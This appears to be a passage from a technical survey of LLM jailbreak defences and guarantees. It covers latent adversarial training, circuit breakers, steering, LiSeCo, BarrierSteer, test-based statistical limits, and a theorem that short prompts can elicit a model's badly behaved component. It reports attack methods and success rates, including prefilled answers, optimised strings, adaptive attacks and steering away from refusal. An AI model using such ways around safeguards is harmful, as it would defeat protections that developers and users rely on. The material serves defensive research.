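Many different jailbreaks may push the activations in similar ways, so training against that push could protect against jailbreaks the developer has never seen. Sheshadri and colleagues changed the activations at four layers, only on the prompt tokens, and added ordinary conversations to the training to preserve the model's other abilities. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, with MMLU accuracy in the last row.

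| Test | Original chat model | More refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the opening of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Attacker adds an optimised string of characters | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many harmful examples plus an optimised string | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

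LAT gave the lowest attack success rate in every row, but it took about nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training and lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points. The results in the last column also reflect training against changes to the token embeddings, so LAT may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers still found jailbreaks by hand.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that this kind of training is too narrow, because each step changes the activations in one way, aimed at one fixed harmful answer, while real jailbreaks may use role play, code or another language. A related approach removes the refusal direction instead of aiming at a fixed answer, but it mostly makes the model comply directly.

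Chen and colleagues' own method learns several steering vectors at once. It adds them at an early layer and measures the average shift each causes at a later layer, across a batch of harmful requests. It then maximises the nuclear norm of these shifts, which grows when the shifts are long and point in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 3 have a nuclear norm of 6 if they are perpendicular, but about 4.2 if they are identical. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to refuse under all the vectors. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues report more varied harmful answers during training and better resistance to jailbreaks afterwards.

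*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes circuit breakers, a training method that changes the activations a model produces while writing harmful text, so that the model can't continue normally. The training also tries to keep activations on harmless text as they were. The method could help even when an attacker has already supplied the opening of a harmful answer. A separate classifier can also detect the changed activations and stop the response.

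Later tests of circuit breakers have been less favourable. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, broke the defence every time with an improved attack on the token embeddings, although an ordinary user can't change those. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tests circuit breakers on 100 prompts with optimised strings of characters. The defence kept 65% of responses safe on Llama 3 and 74% on a second model, while the paper's own method, which rescales selected weights without training, kept 99% and 87% safe. This comparison is small and comes from the developers of a rival method, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that circuit breakers leave a substantial weakness.

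### Whether a prompt can match a steered activation

Researchers often steer a model away from refusal and treat the result as evidence that its safety training is fragile. This would matter more to a company with a closed model if users could produce the same internal state with a prompt. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost certainly no prompt can produce exactly the same state.

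The proof starts from the model's finite vocabulary, which means that all possible prompts can be put in a numbered list. Together, these prompts reach only isolated points in activation space. The space is continuous, so nearly all of it lies between those points. As a simplified example, suppose an activation were a single number and every prompt produced a whole number. Adding a randomly chosen amount, such as 0.317, would almost always give a number that no prompt produces.

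Real steering vectors aren't random, because developers compute them from the model's own activations. The rest of the proof deals with this. For a steered prompt *s* and any candidate prompt *s′*, Mishra and colleagues define the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the weights Θ:

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert h_{s'}(\Theta) - (h_s(\Theta) + v(\Theta)) \rVert^2.$$

The activations match exactly only if *g* is zero. In a transformer with smooth non-linear functions, *g* is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which *g* isn't zero, so it can't be zero everywhere. Randomly initialised weights therefore give an exact match with probability zero, and an earlier result implies that this remains true after a finite amount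 of training. Since there are only countably many pairs of prompts, the probability that at least one pair matches is also zero. Even a vector built to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

The researchers also looked for prompts that would produce the steered activations in three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations, one token at a time, worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token whenever the activations were steered. When the researchers chose the nearest token at each step instead, they usually recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it as it would without steering.

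The theorem is about exact equality, so it doesn't establish how close a prompt can get. In the whole-number example, 7.317 isn't a whole number, but it is close to 7. The theorem also doesn't cover quantization, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory, although the experiments gave similar results on a quantized model.

The lack of an exact match between activations is also weak evidence of a difference in behaviour. The proof builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost never produce the same activations, yet a model can give the same answer to two requests that differ only by a comma. A prompt and a steering vector can likewise lead to the same behaviour through different activations.

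Mishra and colleagues' own experiments include examples of this. When they showed a model up to 64 harmful requests with harmful answers, it became more willing to comply, while its activations moved further from the steered ones. They also forced models to begin their responses with "Here". Llama 3 8B complied with 3.8% of 572 harmful requests normally, 92.8% when it had to begin with "Here", and 99.0% when steered away from refusal. (They counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as compliance.)

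Mishra and colleagues are right that success with steering doesn't prove that users can get the same result without it. A version of Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training (LAT) complied with 91.0% of the requests under steering, but with none when its response had to begin with "Here". Other prompts might still work, so developers need to test prompting and steering separately. The result also shows that LAT doesn't protect against all steering, possibly because Sheshadri and colleagues trained against limited changes to the prompt's tokens, whereas Mishra and colleagues steered every token.

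### Further training after steering

Developers and users often fine-tune a model again after someone has changed its behaviour. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested how further fine-tuning affects steering built into the weights, using five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. To make answers shorter, they found a direction *d* for brevity and edited the matrices that write to the residual stream. As in Steer2Edit, the edit strengthens what a matrix already writes along *d* instead of adding a fixed vector. They then fine-tuned all the weights with either SFT on a public set of instructions and answers or RLHF on a public set of conversations. The table gives the average length, in tokens, of answers to 300 requests for explanations, each with an instruction to be very brief.

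| Model | Original | Steered | Steered, then SFT | Steered, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

On average, most of the brevity seems to have lasted, but the models differed greatly after SFT. All three Llama models stayed at least as brief as before. Qwen lost about 70% of the effect, though that was only 10 tokens, and SOLAR went back to its original length.

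RLHF preserved brevity in every model. The same training without steering gave answers averaging 95.9 tokens, so RLHF alone didn't cause the brevity. Glass and colleagues don't report this comparison for SFT, so some of the Llama models' short answers may have come from the training data.

The obvious explanation for SOLAR's recovery is that SFT undid the edit, but it didn't. To check, the researchers measured how strongly the edited matrices write along *d* and calculated the share of the edit's effect on that strength that training had reversed:

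$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{trained}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{steered}}\rVert}{\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{original}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{steered}}\rVert}.$$

In the brevity experiments, ρ after SFT was at most 0.1% in every model, including SOLAR, and it averaged 0.4% across all experiments. Training changed the weights along *d*, but in a pattern nearly perpendicular to the one that would have reversed the edit. The models must have recovered their old behaviour in some other way, which the researchers have not identified. A developer therefore can't confirm that steering still works by checking that the edit is still in the weights.

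Refusal recovered more than brevity did. Glass and colleagues used steering to remove refusal, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. SFT brought it back to 61%, although only about 0.1% of the training examples were refusals. After RLHF it was 7%. The researchers attribute the difference between refusal and brevity to the SFT data, which included some refusals but few examples that encouraged long answers, but they didn't test this by varying the share of refusals. They also didn't steer a model towards refusal, so the experiment doesn't show whether a safeguard added by steering would fade similarly.

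The experiment also didn't include models fine-tuned to be brief, so it can't show which method lasts longer. Fine-tuned behaviour isn't permanent either, since later training on harmless data can weaken refusal.

Glass and colleagues advise developers to retest the steered behaviour separately for each model after any further training. For developers who apply steering while the model runs, the researchers recommend computing a new vector from the retrained model. They suspect the old direction may no longer control a behaviour that has returned through a different mechanism, but they haven't tested this.

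## What each method can guarantee

If a model refuses all 420 harmful prompts in a test, the result covers only those 420 prompts. A guarantee also covers untested inputs, so it has to specify which inputs it applies to, what property holds for them, with what probability, and under what assumptions. Based on this result, a developer could claim with 95% confidence that the model complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests from the same source as the test prompts. That claim assumes that the prompts were a random sample and that the judge scored every response correctly.

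Guarantees for steering are usually proofs about activations, because the developer chooses the change to them and can calculate the result. In fine-tuning, the developer doesn't choose the weight change Δ*W* directly, so guarantees are mostly statistical and come from testing.

### Keeping activations within a limit

Clamping guarantees that an activation's projection stays within a chosen range, and activation capping does the same for the Assistant Axis. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, let the developer set the range as a score, such as a toxicity of at most 0.5%. At each layer they train a linear probe, a classifier that estimates the score from the dot product *w*·*h*. A limit on the score is then equivalent to a limit *c* on *w*·*h*. If an activation exceeds the limit, LiSeCo makes the smallest correction that brings it back:

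$$h' = h + \frac{c - w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w.$$

Suppose *w* = (3, 4), *h* = (2, 1) and *c* = 5. The dot product is 10, which is 5 over the limit, and ‖*w*‖² is 25. The correction is therefore −0.2 × (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8), which gives *h′* = (1.4, 0.2), whose dot product with *w* is 5. No shorter correction would work, because moving perpendicular to *w* adds length without changing the dot product. An activation of (1, 0) has a dot product of 3, which is below the limit, so LiSeCo does not change it.

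This guarantee holds for every prompt, including any jailbreak, but it covers only the probe's score at the layers where LiSeCo acts. The next layer can push the activation over that layer's limit, so Cheng and Amo Alonso corrected every layer after the eighth.

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested the method on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, using it to reduce toxicity, reduce negative sentiment and switch from English to Spanish. In the middle layers, the probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity, just over 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for language. Training took about two minutes per layer on one GPU. They call the delay during generation negligible, which is plausible because each correction needs only about twice the arithmetic of adding a steering vector.

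The corrected activations stayed within the chosen limits for every model and task, but control over the text was less exact. Tighter limits steadily reduced the share of toxic and negative responses, though even the tightest did not eliminate them. Only the switch to Spanish was nearly complete, with an average probability of Spanish between 0.91 and 0.99. The text's perplexity stayed close to the original model's, but perplexity is a poor measure of fluency.

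### Curved boundaries and several constraints

A linear probe divides activation space with a flat boundary, which may not separate safe activations from unsafe ones well. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, February 2026) trains small neural networks to learn curved boundaries. Each network computes a number *b*(*h*) that should be positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones.

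Their method, BarrierSteer, uses control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep robots and other moving systems out of danger. It treats the activations of successive tokens as positions along a path. Let *u* be the movement from the previous token's activation to the current one, *h<sub>t</sub>*. If *b*(*h<sub>t</sub>*) is negative, BarrierSteer replaces *u* with the closest movement that satisfies

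$$\nabla b(h_t) \cdot u + \alpha\, b(h_t) \ge 0,$$

where ∇*b* points in the direction in which *b* rises fastest, and α is the steering strength. It then adds the new movement to the previous activation.

The LiSeCo example also shows how this works, with the flat boundary *b*(*h*) = 5 − *w*·*h*. The current activation (2, 1) has *b* = −5. At α = 0.01, the strength used in the main experiments, the movement must raise *b* by at least 0.05.

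| Previous activation | Previous *b* | Corrected activation | New *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | (1.154, −0.128) | 2.05 |
| (3, 0) | −4 | (1.874, 0.832) | −3.95 |

In the first case the activation stays in the safe region, but in the second it remains far outside, whereas LiSeCo would have moved it straight to the boundary. Tran and colleagues prove that an activation outside the region approaches it exponentially, under a simplified model of how activations change from one token to the next. At α = 0.01 the remaining violation shrinks by about 1% per token, so halving it would take about 69 tokens. With a curved boundary the result also holds only locally, because the slope of *b* changes as the activation moves.

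Developers can train separate networks for different risks and combine them into one constraint:

$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa\, b_k(h)}.$$

*B* is never larger than the smallest *b<sub>k</sub>*, so a positive *B* means that the activation satisfies every constraint. But *B* can be slightly negative even when every constraint holds, and BarrierSteer would then intervene anyway. With κ = 100, values of 0.10 and 0.02 give *B* = 0.02, but two values of 0.005 give *B* = −0.002.

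Tran and colleagues trained the networks on responses to 320 harmful requests under nine kinds of attack, then tested the same attacks on 80 new requests. They also tried an adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model and was not used in training. The table shows results without and with BarrierSteer.

| Model | Success of the nine attacks | Success of the adaptive attack | Over-refusal | School maths |
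|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70.0% → 53.0% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74.0% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72.0% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62.0% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The method stopped nearly all of the attacks it had trained on, but the adaptive attack still worked against Gemma about half the time, plus or minus 23 percentage points between runs. SaP, an earlier method with flat boundaries, gave almost no protection against the adaptive attack.

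Qwen's maths score fell by almost half, although Tran and colleagues describe the models' usefulness as preserved. Lowering α to 0.001 did not prevent the drop, and a plain steering vector caused a similar one. Raising α to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate on Qwen to 2.7%, but the model refused 77% of harmless prompts and its MMLU score fell from 56% to 38%.

Another test on Qwen used 14 networks, each trained for a different kind of risk. The original model gave harmful responses 22.8% of the time. A single network reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%. Using flat boundaries instead of the networks reduced it to 2.9%.

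BarrierSteer took 2.4 milliseconds to correct each token, while SaP, which searches for each correction by gradient descent, took 140 to 191. Correcting every token of a 500-token response with BarrierSteer would add 1.2 seconds.

### From a safe activation to safe text

A developer who wants to conclude from either method that the text will be safe needs three premises:

1. The activation stays in the chosen region.
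2. Training has drawn the region correctly, so that it separates safe activations from unsafe ones.
3. An activation in the region leads to text with the desired property.

A mathematical proof can show that the activation stays in the region. LiSeCo's proof covers every input, at the layers where the method acts. BarrierSteer's proof is weaker, and in the second row of the earlier example the activation is still outside the region after the correction.

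The region's accuracy depends on the probes' training data. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained their language probes only on English and Spanish sentences from news, travel and textbook sites. On computer code, Gemma's average probability of writing Spanish fell to 0.29, even though LiSeCo had moved every activation to the "Spanish" side. On unfamiliar kinds of text, the model often wrote French or Portuguese instead. The probes had learned only to separate Spanish from English, so the "Spanish" region probably included similar languages too.

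A different weakness of BarrierSteer is that some of its training activations have the wrong label. Tran and colleagues label every token of a harmful response as unsafe, even the tokens in a harmless opening sentence.

Even if the region is correct, keeping activations inside it may not control the text, because a direction that detects a property well may steer poorly, as AxBench showed. LiSeCo's toxicity probes were more accurate than its sentiment probes, yet it could vary sentiment over a wider range than toxicity.

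Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that controlling a model's activations also controls its text if the probe's score for every possible activation equals the score of the resulting text. They acknowledge that this condition rarely holds in practice. It can't hold exactly if the model picks its tokens at random, because the same activation can then lead to texts with different scores.

More data can make it more likely that the region is correct and controls the text, but only for inputs like those in the data. The adaptive attack's success against Gemma shows that at least one premise failed, though not which one. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies to activations and is not a worst-case guarantee for the text.

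### A guarantee that depends on the prompt

Wolf and colleagues proved a lower limit on good behaviour under steering. The limit applies to the probabilities of answers, so for a one-token answer the softmax formula covers the step from activation to output. Their assumptions have to hold again at every token for longer answers.

The other two premises are less secure because they depend on the theorem's assumptions about how far steering moves the last activation (λ) and how strongly that movement favours aligned answers (Δ). Only measurements on a particular model can support these assumptions, and the researchers' own measurements only partly supported them.

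They conclude that strong enough steering produces an aligned response to any adversarial prompt. To see what "strong enough" means, the formula can be solved for the strength *r* that raises the behaviour score from *B*₀ to a target *B*:

$$r \ge \frac{2}{\Delta\lambda}\,(\operatorname{arctanh} B - \operatorname{arctanh} B_0).$$

(The 2 corrects an error in the theorem's statement.) With Δλ = 1 and a target of 0.9, the required strength is 5.9 if the prompt has lowered the score to −0.9, and 10.5 if the prompt has lowered it to −0.999. The required strength grows without limit as the starting score approaches −1.

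Some steering strength is enough for any given prompt, but no single strength is enough for all of them. The formula in their corollary doesn't show this because it uses an upper bound on the starting score where the calculation needs a lower bound. Δ and λ can also vary with the prompt. A developer who fixes the strength in advance therefore has a guarantee only for prompts that don't lower the score too far, and raising the strength to cover more prompts will damage the model's other abilities.

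### Different vectors with the same effect

LiSeCo's probes and ordinary steering vectors both rely on a direction estimated from data. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a direction's effect on behaviour can't justify treating it as the model's own representation of a concept, because many other vectors would have the same effect. People often treat directions as such representations, for example by calling one "the honesty direction".

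Their proof uses a linear approximation. A small steering vector changes the model's output scores by about α*Jv*, where the Jacobian *J* lists how fast each output score changes with each number in the activation. If *v*₀ is a direction that the later layers ignore, then *Jv*₀ = 0 and

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv.$$

Suppose an activation has three numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*), and the later layers turn them into two output scores, *x* + *z* and *y* + *z*. The steering vector (2, 0, 1) raises the scores by 3 and 1. The vector (−3, −5, 6) has the same effect, although it is perpendicular to the first. Someone who measures only the outputs can't tell which vector represents the concept.

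The proof requires a direction that later layers ignore, which real models may not have. A model typically has tens of thousands of output scores and only a few thousand numbers per activation, so each direction could affect at least one score. *J* also changes with the prompt, and later layers would have to ignore *v*₀ for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath's evidence doesn't establish that such directions exist. They report that activations from 200 prompts varied along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B, but 200 activations can't vary along more than 200 dimensions in any model, and later layers may still respond to directions in which activations rarely vary.

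They also tested the idea directly on this model and on Qwen 2.5 3B. They made steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, and added a random perpendicular vector to each. This usually changed the trait scores little, but it changed the scores for the next token 54% to 105% as much as applying the original steering vector had. The original and altered vectors therefore had roughly the same effect on the trait but clearly different effects on the output as a whole, so one could have side effects that the other lacks.

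Extra assumptions can make the vector unique. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* lists four:

- The underlying traits are statistically independent.
- The true vector is sparse, with few numbers other than zero.
- The researchers have data from several environments.
- The vectors at different layers are related in a consistent way.

In the three-number example, suppose steering raises both scores by 3. Many vectors would do that, but only (0, 0, 3) does it with a single nonzero number. The researcher would need a reason to believe that the model's vector is that sparse. Testing the vectors on new topics and genres did not distinguish them, and Venkatesh and Kurapath have not tested whether the other assumptions help.

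If adding a steering vector makes a model more honest, a developer still can't conclude that the vector is the model's concept of honesty, or that removing it would remove honesty. Similarly, limiting the projection of a model's activations onto one refusal direction guarantees only that this projection stays within the limit, and other directions may still affect refusal.

### What a test without failures supports

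For a fine-tuned model, a developer can get a statistical guarantee from held-out prompts, which played no part in training. Suppose the model fails on an unknown share *p* of prompts. The probability that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If that probability is below 5%, the developer can rule out *p* with 95% confidence, so the upper limit is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

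| Test result | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| No failures in 300 prompts | 1.0% |
| No failures in 3,000 prompts | 0.10% |
| 3 failures in 3,000 prompts | 0.26% |
| No failures in 30,000 prompts | 0.010% |

If a model answers 3,000 prompts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be close to 0.1%, or about 1,000 failures in a million such prompts.

The prompts also have to be independent. Goyal and Daumé's jailbreak test combined 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests, for 2,500 prompts. If success depended only on the jailbreak, the effective sample size would be 25, and a perfect score would only show that the failure rate is below about 11%. The limit also rises if the judge misses failures. For 3,000 prompts, it goes from 0.10% to 0.11% if the judge misses one failure in ten, and doubles if the judge misses half.

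The limit applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the test. For example, a test in English doesn't support a claim about Korean, and a test with last year's jailbreaks doesn't support a claim about next year's. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out examples to keep an error rate below a chosen level, usually relies on a similar match between those examples and the prompts the model gets in use.

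A steered or prompted model can have the same guarantee as a fine-tuned one, provided that the developer tests it as users will encounter it. Adjustable steering needs more testing, because each strength is effectively a different model. If a developer tries 14 strengths on the same 3,000 prompts and picks one with no failures, a simple correction for having 14 chances to pass raises the limit from 0.10% to 0.19%. If the chosen strength also has no failures on 3,000 new prompts, the limit returns to 0.10%.

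### Long prompts and frozen models

An attacker doesn't pick prompts at random, and may need only one that works. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that such a prompt exists for any frozen model (one whose weights no longer change) that meets certain conditions. They describe the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture:

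$$P = q\,P_{\text{bad}} + (1-q)\,P_{\text{good}}.$$

The weight *q* of the badly behaved part can be tiny but not zero. That part has to behave badly after every prompt, and its sentences have to remain distinguishable from those of the good part. The number β measures this difference as a KL divergence per sentence.

The attacker writes a prompt in the style of the bad part. Each sentence is evidence that the text comes from that part, and on average it multiplies the odds by about *e*<sup>β</sup>. To bring the model's behaviour within ε of the bad part's guaranteed level, the attacker needs about

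$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{q} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences. Suppose *q* is *e*⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion, and β is 10, values within the ranges that the researchers estimated for Llama models. One sentence raises the odds of the bad part to about 1 in 22,000, two make them even, and three make them about 22,000 to 1. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If more safety training made *q* a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only one more sentence.

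Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues made a stand-in for the badly behaved one by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B Chat with LoRA to be disagreeable. They then gave sentences sampled from the stand-in to the original chat model, which began to behave like it after about three sentences, close to the predicted length. A system prompt with instructions to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The experiments covered disagreeableness and anti-immigration views, so they don't show that three sentences would be enough to make a model help with a weapon.

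The assumption that the bad part stays bad after every prompt is strong. Qi and colleagues trained a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer, which works against this persistence. But the theorem would still apply if any persistently bad part survived that training, however small its weight. A developer may get some protection by limiting prompt length, because a smaller *q* requires a longer attack.

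A fixed steering vector can't escape this result, although Wolf and colleagues argue in their later paper that steering has an inherent advantage because only methods that alter the model while it runs can escape it. Adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to changing a bias, so the edited model is as fixed as any other. If it still contains a persistently bad part, the 2023 theorem applies to it too. The two theorems are compatible because under the steering guarantee the developer chooses the strength after the attacker has chosen the prompt, whereas in the 2023 result the attacker chooses last.
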